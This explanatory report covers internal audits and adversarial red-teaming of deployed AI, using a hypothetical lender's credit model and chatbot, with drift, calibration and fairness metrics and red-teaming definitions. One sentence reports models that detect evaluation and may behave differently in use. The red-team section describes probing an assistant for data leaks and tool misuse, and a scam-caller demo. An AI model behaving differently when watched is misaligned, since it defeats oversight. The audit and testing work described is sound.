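# Internal audits and adversarial red-teaming of deployed AI models: what each involves and how often organisations do them

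## Why a model needs checking after it goes live

Organisations can check the AI models they already use through internal audits and adversarial red-teaming. In an internal audit, people inside the organisation who neither built nor run a model compare it, its documentation and the controls around it with set criteria, such as a law, a company policy or a maximum error rate. They record each shortfall as a finding, which somebody then has to fix. In red-teaming, people with permission to attack the system, or software they have written, try to make it misbehave or cause harm, and the organisation fixes the weaknesses they find.

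Internal audits and red-teaming exist because a model can pass its tests before launch and still go wrong a year later, sometimes without anyone having changed it.

### Models, systems and who is responsible for them

A machine-learning model is a set of calculations with numerical settings, called parameters, that a computer has worked out from data. It takes an input, such as an applicant's income and debts or a customer's question, and produces a number or a paragraph. People rarely use a model on its own. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for definitions and found the boundary between "model" and "system" unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the calculations), and that a system is the model plus other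 components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Similarly, a recital of the European Union's AI Act, in *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential parts of AI systems that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

The difference between a model and the system built around it can decide who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court found fault with the system they had assembled, because the parts they had added drew the behaviour out of the underlying model. An inspection of that model alone could easily have missed the problem. It makes sense for a check to treat the instructions, data sources, filters and connected tools as part of the system, along with the people who act on its output, because a wrong score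 does no damage until somebody relies on it.

Responsibility is also divided between the developer, who builds a model, and the deployer, who puts it to use. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal use. One organisation can be both. Most businesses that use AI are probably only deployers, since the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that industries most commonly get their AI as free or purchased software.

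A hypothetical lender could be both a developer and a deployer. It has built a credit-scoring model that estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. If the estimate is below a set figure, the loan is approved automatically, and if it is above, a loan officer decides. The lender also runs a customer-service assistant on its website, using a vendor's language model. It has added written instructions, product documents, a filter for unsuitable replies and a tool that looks up a customer's balance. The lender is both developer and deployer of the credit model, but only the deployer of the vendor's model. However, the AI Act calls a company that integrates a model into its own system a "downstream provider", so a European lender could have a developer's duties for the assistant as a whole with no control over the model inside it.

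### What changes after launch

A credit model can become less reliable after it goes live because the applicants or the economy change. Suppose a lender trained its model on loans to salaried people who came in through branches, then began advertising on a site for freelancers, whose income is irregular. The model now scores people unlike those in its training data. Even if the applicants stay the same, the economy can change. Of every 1,000 borrowers to whom the model gives a 5% chance of default, 50 might default before a rise in interest rates and 80 after it, while their score stays at 5%. Specialists call both kinds of change drift. US bank regulators treat it as routine. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance and market conditions as things that ongoing monitoring should take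 into account.

The lender can quickly spot the freelancers among its applicants by comparing this month's applications with the training data. It can't detect a change in how those applications relate to defaults until loans have had time to go bad. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies this delay as a general problem. Drawing on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers, it reports, among other obstacles, that the true answers needed to check a live model often arrive late, cost a lot to collect or never arrive. The lender has a version of the last problem, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

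Unlike the credit model, the assistant can change because its vendor replaces the language model with a newer version. Even if the lender's instructions, documents and tools stay the same, the new version may respond differently to the same instruction or refuse requests that the old one granted. The lender's test results then describe a model its customers no longer use. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues named "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" as a difficulty, along with making sure that new features fit company policy before anyone switches them on. These practitioners' accounts don't show how often an update breaks something, though it is clear how one could. A deployer has limited means of seeing such changes from outside. Even with conventional models, the Federal Reserve points out, a bank may not receive the code, data or method behind a vendor's product.

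Some changes come from the lender itself, as when staff reword the assistant's instructions after a complaint, add a new leaflet to its documents, or connect a tool that can move a customer's payment date. Before it has that tool, the worst the assistant can do is give a wrong answer or reveal a balance to the wrong person. Afterwards, it can alter an account. People tend to call such a system an agent. The AI Act does not define that word, and the European Commission applies the ordinary rules for models and systems to agents. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects whether a system meets the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Adding a payment tool might qualify, but a dozen small edits to the wording probably would not, even if together they changed the assistant's behaviour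 more.

People also find new uses for a model. The lender's collections team starts using the credit scores to decide whom to call first about late payments. But the scores estimate whether a new applicant will default, not whether an existing borrower will respond to a call. The model hasn't changed, and it may still be excellent at its original task. The Federal Reserve says that even a sound bank model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it, and that extending a model to a new use calls for reassessing its limits.

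Some new uses of AI are missing from the organisation's records. Rao and colleagues report that employees with approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for certain queries. The ONS found in mid-2026 that 55% of working people in Great Britain reported using AI for work or education, while 35% of UK businesses with 10 or more employees reported using it. The gap does not measure unauthorised use, because the first figure includes self-employed people and people using AI to study, but it suggests that an auditor who starts with the official list of systems will miss some.

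### Why a test before launch is not enough

Much of this happens after launch, so a launch test cannot catch it. For example, nobody can test a version that the vendor has not released. But launch tests also have weaknesses that would matter even if nothing changed.

Tests before launch can miss problems because testers work in controlled settings with inputs they thought of themselves, while real customers misspell things, change the subject and paste in whole emails. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so a test only samples its behaviour. Suppose a lender's assistant discloses something it should not in one conversation out of 1,000. A test of 500 conversations would have about a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of finding nothing wrong. If the live assistant then handles 50,000 conversations a month, the lender should expect about 50 disclosures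 a month. This calculation assumes that customers behave like the testers, but people trying to extract somebody else's account details do not, which is one reason to use a red team.

Rao and colleagues mention that researchers have found models that could detect when they were being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use. This is a concern for advanced language models, but not for credit-scoring models.

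Sometimes a model goes live before its launch testing is finished. The Federal Reserve generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it, but accepts that an urgent business need may require earlier use. Validation tests whether the model is soundly built and performs as intended. A bank that uses a model before validating it should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

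Testing before launch is still useful because it gives the lender a baseline, without which nobody could tell that performance had slipped. Monitoring, the frequent measurement of a live model's inputs, outputs and errors, lets the lender compare later performance with that baseline, and it may catch most ordinary drift in the credit model. But monitoring covers only what somebody chose to measure, and the people in charge of it usually have an interest in good results. One participant in the workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

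### Who checks whom

Large organisations usually answer that question by separating the people who run something from the people who check it. The standard scheme is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA issued a revised version on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. At the lender, the scheme would work roughly as follows.

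- The first line is the team that runs the credit model or the assistant. It owns the risk, operates the controls and does the daily monitoring.
- The second line is the risk function, which brings specialist knowledge and challenges the first. Its staff might validate the credit model or dispute the choice of cut-off score.
- Internal audit is the third line. It examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and, as Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, explains, it reports to the board so that managers cannot lean on it.

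The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks divides the work similarly. It calls the second line's work "effective challenge" and says the people who do it should have enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get something changed. Internal audit, where it is involved, would judge whether the validation and the rest of the bank's model risk management are rigorous, generally without repeating the validation. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI, so at a large bank it would apply to the credit model but not the assistant. For the assistant, the Federal Reserve leaves banks to work out suitable controls from their general risk practices.

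Real organisations are less neatly divided than the scheme. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, complains that the new description of the second line is so broad that many functions would fit it, and that information security seems to belong in two lines because it both operates controls and advises on them. If the lender's security staff red-team an assistant whose filters they set up, they are testing their own work.

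Some internal audit teams have the same problem. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* surveyed more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025. Of those who answered, 72% said their organisation used the Three Lines Model to divide second-line from third-line roles, and 32% said their head of internal audit was also responsible for at least some second-line work. A head of audit who also runs risk management needs someone else to audit the risk function. The respondents all worked in audit or risk, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to businesses in general, many of which are too small to have either department.

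### How many businesses use AI

Any figure for how many organisations audit or red-team their models needs a base, and the first one to consider is the number that use AI at all. In the UK, about 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees used at least one AI technology in the second half of June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023, according to the latest ONS figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) has data to 3 May 2026. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports the 2025 figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency.

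| Place and date | Businesses counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2026 | 10 or more employees | 35% |
| UK, June 2026 | 0 to 9 employees | 28% |
| UK, June 2026 | 250 or more employees | 49% |
| US, to May 2026 | All sizes | 19.8% |
| US, to May 2026 | 250 or more employees | 37% |
| US, to May 2026 | Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| EU, 2025 | 10 or more employees | 20% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The ONS gives businesses a list of technologies and counts those that report using at least one, whereas the Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The British survey also excludes finance and insurance, the lender's own sector, so the nearest substitute is the American figure of 33.9%. Only 26.7% of the businesses the ONS approached replied, although that was 38,637 businesses.

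Estimates of how many firms use AI can vary widely with who is surveyed and how firms are counted. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms and 78% of US firms reported using at least one AI technology. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of American firms around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because larger firms use AI more.

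A business that uses AI may also use very little of it. Of the UK businesses with 10 or more employees that use AI, only 10% told the ONS they use it extensively. Across all businesses of that size, 18% use large language models, the technology behind the lender's assistant, and 12% use machine learning to process data, which is closer to the lender's credit model. A firm whose staff occasionally tidy up a letter with a free chatbot has much less to audit than the lender.

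A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which businesses it counts. If a survey found that 40% of AI-using businesses audited their models, and 35% of its sample used AI, as in the ONS figures, then 14% of all businesses with 10 or more employees would be auditing theirs.

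## What a routine internal audit covers

An internal audit involves criteria, evidence, independence and a report. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far the criteria are met. The Bureau of Indian Standards' national edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the text unchanged.

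The criteria have to be specific enough for two auditors to reach the same answer. The lender's auditors can check whether actual defaults in each score band stay within 20% of predicted defaults, but "the credit model should be accurate" leaves too much room for opinion. Evidence means records that another person could examine, such as last year's loan decisions. A manager's assurance that the model works is weak evidence. Independence means that the auditors did not build or run the model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside firm can carry out an internal audit on the organisation's behalf. The report goes to people who can order changes, and it should show them how the evidence supports each finding.

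### How an audit differs from other checks

Several other checks look at the same model, and people sometimes call all of them audits.

| Check | Main question | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Is the live model still behaving as expected? | The team that runs it |
| Model validation | Is the model sound, and does it perform well enough for its use? | Risk specialists or outside experts |
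| Impact assessment | Whom could the system affect, and how badly? | The team planning to use it, often with lawyers |
| Internal audit | Do the model and its controls meet the criteria? | Internal auditors, or a firm acting for them |
| Certification audit | Does the organisation meet a published standard? | An outside certification body |

Validation is the easiest to confuse with an audit, because both may involve calculating the same default rate. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on banks' models, divides validation into three components:

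- Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, along with the tests its developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected.

A bank's internal auditors generally assess the work of its model validators without repeating it, and check whether staff follow the bank's policies. For example, a validator might test whether a credit model separates borrowers who repay from those who don't, while an auditor checks whether the validator had the data and expertise to do that and whether the bank acted on the result. The auditor may still recalculate a few figures to test the validator's work. A small lender with no validators would first have to pay someone to test the model, because its auditors would have no validation work to evaluate.

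US banks have recently gained more freedom in how they organise model audits and validation. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the previous guidance, from 2011, listed specific tasks for internal audit and detailed separate reporting lines for validators. The new guidance, SR 26-2, drops both. The Federal Reserve also states that it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although it can still act against unsafe practices. Auditors must therefore take more of their criteria from the bank's own policies, and if those policies are vague, the audit probably will be too.

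### Two templates for an audit

Banks audited their models long before most companies had any AI to audit. Outside banking, much current practice goes back to a framework in Raji, Smart and colleagues' *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their audit has five stages, each of which leaves documents behind:

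1. Scoping: the auditors review the system's purpose and assess whom it might harm, and how severely.
2. Mapping: they identify and interview the people involved, and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", an engineering method for listing in advance what could go wrong.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the product team should have produced, including a model card, which describes a model's intended use and performance, and a datasheet on the data behind it.
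4. Testing: they try to provoke the failures on their list and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a plan for fixes with the engineers and write the report.

Adversarial testing, which overlaps heavily with red-teaming, is one step in this kind of audit. Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, so auditors can suspect a weakness with older faces before they run any tests. Because both products are invented, the examples offer no evidence about how well the method works inside a real company.

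The framework also needs adapting for a deployed model. Raji and colleagues designed it for use before launch, while a company can still cancel the product, though they recommend adversarial testing afterwards too. Auditors of a live model can use logs, complaints and actual outcomes. The criteria are another difficulty, because the framework measures a product against the company's own AI principles, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge critics find vague. They don't specify how large a performance gap between groups is acceptable, but suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, so an audit can turn into reputation management.

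The US National Institute of Standards and Technology received the paper by Raji and colleagues in August 2021 while preparing its AI risk management framework, though that doesn't show how much the paper influenced policymakers. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed the field and found that AI audits remained poorly defined. It argued that outsiders therefore can't easily verify a company's claim that its product has been audited.

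ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, gives organisations a common set of criteria. In an internal audit under the standard, auditors examine the "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. They check whether this system meets the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether people put it into practice. The organisation must define the objectives, criteria and scope of each audit, choose impartial auditors, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records.

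An annex lists controls that the auditors may test. These cover the quality and origin of data, monitoring, suppliers, use of a system within its intended purpose, and event logs, which an organisation must keep at least while the system is in use. An organisation can leave out controls it does not need if it justifies each omission in a "statement of applicability". Auditors would benefit from reading that statement first, because an organisation could use an omission to keep an awkward subject out of the audit.

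A lender can meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still have a poor credit model. The standard requires the lender to decide what to measure and to keep the results, but it sets no maximum error rate for a credit model, so the lender has to set its own.

### One audit of the credit model

Suppose the lender's auditors examine a year of the credit model's decisions. They begin with the inventory of the lender's models. The Federal Reserve says an effective inventory has enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The credit model's entry might name its owner, its approved uses, the version in service and the date of its last validation. The auditors compare the entry with other records, such as a log of which departments request scores. They notice that the collections team has been requesting scores for months, although the inventory mentions only new loans. They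 can report this mismatch as a finding without any statistical analysis.

Next comes the scope. The Federal Reserve suggests judging a model's "materiality" from its purpose and from how much business depends on its output. A bank may do little more than list and watch an immaterial model. One that approves loans by itself deserves a full audit. The scope document names the period, the model version and the criteria, which at the lender might include these:

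- Someone other than the developers has validated the version in service.
- The model's owner investigates every drift alarm within ten working days.
- In each score band, actual defaults stay within 20% of predicted defaults.
- Loan officers record a reason whenever they depart from the model's recommendation.

The auditors then read the model's documentation, the validation report and the minutes of the meeting where the model was approved. They also interview the developers and the loan officers, because documents mostly describe how people meant to work. For example, the manual may require officers to review each referred application in full, while an officer explains that on busy days they approve anything close to the cut-off with little review. Neither account proves what happens in practice, but the auditors can use the contradiction to decide what to investigate.

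To check the data, auditors might trace a sample of 60 applications from the customer's form to the numbers that reached the model. This gives an error rate and may reveal a pattern, such as monthly incomes in a field meant for annual ones. Auditors also check that each input still means what it used to. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up every potential customer's credit record for its marketing, which adds an enquiry to each record. The model then rates all these customers as riskier, although they are no more likely to default than before.

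When auditors check how validators reviewed the model's design, they look for the validators' objections, the developers' answers and any changes that followed. These records should show whether the validators questioned the definition of default or the choice of variables, and whether they tried a simpler model. A validation report with no objections should make an auditor suspicious.

Checking the outcomes takes more calculation. The auditors compare the model's past predictions with what borrowers went on to do, and they compare approval rates between groups of applicants. They would normally calculate some of these figures from the raw records. If their results differ from the validators', the rest of the validation report comes into doubt.

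Monitoring logs show whether anyone responded to a warning. Suppose the log contains a drift alarm from 3 March, and the first note of an investigation dates from 20 May. The lender has missed its ten-day limit, even if the investigation found nothing wrong.

The auditors use the access lists to find out who can alter the model or the cut-off score, and they check whether those people still need that access. They compare the version in service with the version that the validators approved. For a sample of changes, they ask to see the request, the test results and the approval. The sample should include changes to the cut-off, because editing that one number may affect more applicants than completely rebuilding the model.

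The auditors next review human overrides. The lender's loan officers decide the applications that the model refers to them, and they can also stop an automatic approval. The auditors check how often officers depart from the model's recommendation, why they do so and with what results. If officers approve 95% of referred applications, they may be approving without much thought, or the cut-off may be too strict. The later default rate on those loans helps to show which. According to Orrick, the 2011 bank guidance discussed override analysis in detail and the 2026 version does not, so a bank that follows the new text closely could drop a useful test.

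Complaints can reveal mistakes that don't appear in the lender's other records, such as wrongful refusals, which don't show up in the default figures. If 15 refused applicants complain about the same out-of-date debt on their records, the auditors have probably found a data error that affects many more people who didn't complain.

The report sets out each finding with its criterion, evidence, cause and likely consequences, and it gives a named person a deadline to fix the problem. For the late investigation, the auditors might write that the policy allows 10 working days, that the team took 11 weeks, and that the alarms went to a single analyst who was on leave.

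ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to correct a fault and deal with its consequences, look for its cause and for similar faults elsewhere, and review whether the correction worked. Besides adding a second name to the mailing list, the lender would have to check who receives the alarms for its other models and reconsider any loans that the drift affected in those 11 weeks. The auditors could set off a test alarm before closing the finding.

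### Measuring drift

The most common measure of drift in the mix of applicants is the population stability index (PSI). An auditor sorts applicants into bands and compares the share now in each band with the share when the developers built the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender has four score bands that each held 25% of the original applicants.

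| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 4 (highest risk) | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The lender's 0.23 is just below the top category. The PSI doesn't show the direction of the change. These applicants have become safer on average, but the PSI would be the same if the 40% were in band 4 and the 10% in band 1.

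Auditors can also calculate the PSI for individual inputs. *CredWise* (2026), a study of a credit-risk system, compares loans from 2007 to 2016 with loans from 2017 and 2018. The PSI for the share of revolving credit that borrowers were using was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018. The PSI for annual income was 0.01 in both years. The researchers point out that drift alone doesn't establish that a model has got worse, but it does give the lender a reason to check.

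The 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds are conventions, which du Pisanie and colleagues attribute to the credit-scoring writer Edward Lewis. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, finds no statistical justification for them. The thresholds stay fixed, although the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of applicants and bands. A corrected test, which Ba credits to Yurdakul and Naranjo (2021), multiplies the PSI by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of people in the old and new samples. The auditor compares the result with a value from the chi-square distribution, which describes how much variation to expect from chance. For four bands and a 5% risk of a false alarm, that value is 7.81.

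If the lender has 10,000 people in its original sample and 1,000 new applicants, a PSI above about 0.009 is more than chance would usually produce. With only 40 new applicants, that threshold rises to about 0.20. A PSI of 0.15 is therefore strong evidence of drift with 1,000 new applicants but could easily be chance with 40, even though its meaning under the rule of thumb is the same in both cases.

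In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring to measure how often small samples raise false alarms. Singh drew each day's cases at random from the same public dataset about people's incomes, so no real drift could occur. With an alarm threshold of 0.2 and ten bands, the population stability index (PSI) gave a false alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, on about 12 days when there were 150, and on fewer than two when there were 200. A lender with few applications should therefore pool several weeks of applications before calculating the index, because staff who see frequent false alarms will learn to ignore them.

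Very large samples create the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of 100,000 customers when a bank builds its model and 50.5% of another 100,000 later. A standard test finds this change statistically significant, although hardly any banker would care about half a percentage point. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001. The old thresholds therefore have some use as a rough guide to whether a change is big enough to matter, while the corrected test shows whether it is likely to be real.

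Small bands can also cause false alarms, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). If the lender expects 1% of applicants in a band and 8% turn up there, that band alone adds 0.15 to the index. When a band has no applicants in one of the samples, the PSI becomes infinite, so auditors have to merge bands or use another measure. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related index that stays finite.

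### Measuring calibration and unequal approval

Once enough time has passed, the auditors can check calibration, meaning whether the predicted number of defaults matches the actual number. They divide actual defaults by predicted defaults in each score band. In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted instead of the predicted 50, so the ratio is 1.6, far outside the lender's 20% limit.

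The same ratio can be much weaker evidence of miscalibration in a smaller group. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with a 5% risk over 12 months, of whom a bank should expect five to default. If eight did, the ratio would again be 1.6, but even with a perfectly calibrated model, there would be eight or more defaults about 13% of the time. The chance of 80 or more defaults among 1,000 customers is below one in 10,000. These figures assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many get into difficulty together, so large deviations are more common than calculated here.

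The lender's own 20% limit has a similar weakness. In a band of 1,000 loans at 5% risk, even a perfect model would break the limit about one time in eight. With several bands, the auditors should expect an occasional breach and look for repeated ones. They should also avoid judging the model on the overall default rate, since errors can cancel out. If the model predicts default rates of 2% and 8% for two equally large bands, and the actual rates are 4% and 6%, the overall rate is still 5%, as predicted.

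To compare how the lender treats different groups, auditors often use the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = one group's approval rate ÷ the approval rate of the most favoured group

If a lender approves 30% of applicants under 30 and 45% of those aged 45 to 60, the younger group's approval rate is 0.67 times the older group's. That is below 0.8, the minimum under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from 1978 US hiring guidelines.

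The 0.67 ratio is less reliable when fewer people apply. Suppose the lender approved 12 of 40 younger applicants and 180 of 400 older ones. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, is then about 0.41 to 1.08. This range includes 1, so the data are compatible with equal treatment. Approving three more younger applicants would have raised the ratio to 0.83, above the threshold. With the same approval rates but 1,000 younger and 10,000 older applicants, the interval is about 0.60 to 0.73, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

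The ratio can also hide large differences. Approval rates of 80% and 98% give 0.82, which passes, although the lender refuses the first group ten times as often as the second. A low ratio also doesn't identify the cause of the difference. Younger applicants, for example, may have shorter payment histories or a higher risk of default. Auditors can investigate the cause by checking calibration separately for each group. If younger borrowers default less often than their scores predict, the model overstates their risk, and the lender is probably turning away people it should approve.

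The legal basis for these comparisons has weakened in the United States. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 guidelines were inconsistent with federal employment law. The government's personnel office removed them from its regulations on 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final decision for November, according to the National Law Review.

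The hiring guidelines never covered loans, but US credit rules had a similar principle, the "effects test". Under it, a lender's practice could be illegal if it looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* traces the test to 1977 and criticises its removal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted the test from the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026, having already stopped using it in supervision. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that it is unclear whether the courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law.

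An American lender's audit of its 2026 decisions would therefore cover some made before the change and some made after it. The lender can still calculate the impact ratio, which depends on its approvals and not on the law. But it should write down its own threshold and reasons in advance, because if it waited until it had seen the result, it could choose a threshold that it passes.

### What changes for the assistant

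The lender can't inspect the code, parameters or training data of the language model behind its customer-service assistant, because the vendor keeps them private. Raji and colleagues identify this lack of access as the basic weakness of external audits, in which the auditors can often see only a system's outputs. The lender's internal auditors face the same limitation when they examine the vendor's model, but they have full access to everything the lender has built around it.

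| Step | Credit model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trace applications from form to model | Check the product documents it draws on; read the vendor's account of its training data |
| Design | Read the developers' choices and the validators' objections | Read the lender's instructions and filter rules, and its reasons for choosing this vendor |
| Outcomes | Compare predicted with actual defaults | Grade a sample of conversations against the criteria |
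| Change controls | Compare the live version with the validated one | Check how the lender learns of a new version and whether it repeats its tests |
| Human overrides | Review officers' decisions and reasons | Review when staff took over a conversation, and why |

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but the lender can apply the principles in the guidance's section on vendors' products to the assistant. Under that section, banks should learn what they can about a vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and document and justify any changes they make to suit their own business. The assistant's instructions and filters are changes of this kind, so the lender's auditors should expect to find a record of who wrote them and why.

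Some of the best evidence comes from the connected tools, because they are ordinary software. Auditors can log in as one test customer and ask the assistant for another's balance. A stronger test is to check whether the balance tool itself rejects requests for any account other than the logged-in customer's. If it does, a mistake by the language model can't release someone else's balance through that tool. If the only protection is an instruction telling the assistant to be careful, that is a serious finding, and auditors can identify it without reading any conversations.

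The auditors will also want the contract and the version history. They check whether the vendor has to announce a new model in advance and whether the lender can stay on the old one while it tests. They also check whether each stored conversation is labelled with the version that produced it, because without that label they can't tell whether a run of bad answers began with an update. If the vendor offers a certificate or an outside auditor's report, they need to read its scope carefully, since a certificate for how the vendor manages its AI is little evidence that the assistant gives the lender's customers correct answers.

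Only some of the calculations for the credit model apply to the assistant. The assistant doesn't predict a probability, so the lender can't check its calibration in the same sense. The lender can still measure drift by sorting customers' questions into fixed topics and comparing each topic's share from month to month. A sudden rise in questions about missed payments would show that people are using the assistant for something its original tests may barely have covered.

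To assess accuracy, the auditors have to read conversations, or grade them with software and check a portion by hand. Suppose they review 300 conversations at random and find none in which the assistant disclosed something it should not have. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 500 disclosures a month if there were 50,000 conversations. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it would still contain few deliberate attempts to extract information.

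## What adversarial red-teaming involves

A red team behaves like a fraudster, trying to make the lender's assistant leak data, give harmful advice or misuse its tools. The lender needs this test because an auditor who reads 300 random conversations learns how the assistant treats ordinary customers, but not how it treats a fraudster.

### From war games to AI

The term "red-teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams and trained officers to challenge the assumptions behind their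 own side's plans.

Computer security specialists took up red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. Later red teams also tested locks and sent staff fake emails. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Few other people in AI knew the term until after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

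### What official definitions include

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The definition doesn't require anyone to play an attacker, so a routine check of an AI assistant's answers about interest rates could qualify. President Biden's executive order on AI was more specific. It mentioned adversarial methods and gave harmful or discriminatory outputs as examples of flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

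The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, uses a broader definition in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). The definition covers gaps in safety, security, trust and performance, both in the model and in every layer of software connected to it. A team following the guide at the lender would test the vendor's model, the lender's instructions and filters, the surrounding software such as the balance tool, and the ways people might manipulate the assistant while it is running.

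The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines red-teaming as a check, based on how attackers behave, of whether an organisation's safeguards and response arrangements are effective. The test therefore includes the lender's staff. If the assistant leaks a balance on Saturday night, the team would want to know whether anyone notices before Monday.

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a narrower exercise, in which testers attack a model with a range of prompts (the text users send it) to see whether it can generate harmful content. A team that did only this could report that the assistant never writes anything offensive, but miss a payment tool that accepts requests for any account. When a vendor advertises a "red-teamed" product, the lender should therefore ask what the testers attacked.

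### How red-teaming differs from other tests

Adversarial red-teaming most closely resembles penetration testing, in which testers look for a way into a computer system. Penetration testers usually know when they have succeeded, because they hold an administrator's password or a copy of a database. Red-teamers may look for the same weaknesses. Microsoft's team, for example, found an outdated component in a video-processing product that could have let an attacker reach internal resources, a fault unrelated to the AI model. But red-teamers also examine the content of a model's replies, where success is harder to define. OWASP points out that these replies vary, so testers have to distinguish the effect of an attack from the model's normal errors.

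A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a method of scoring the answers. The lender could use one to compare three vendors' models quickly, but it would cover only harms that somebody had already written questions about. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a harm that existing benchmarks might miss. The team was concerned that newer models might be unusually persuasive, so it connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. Findings like this can later become questions in a new benchmark.

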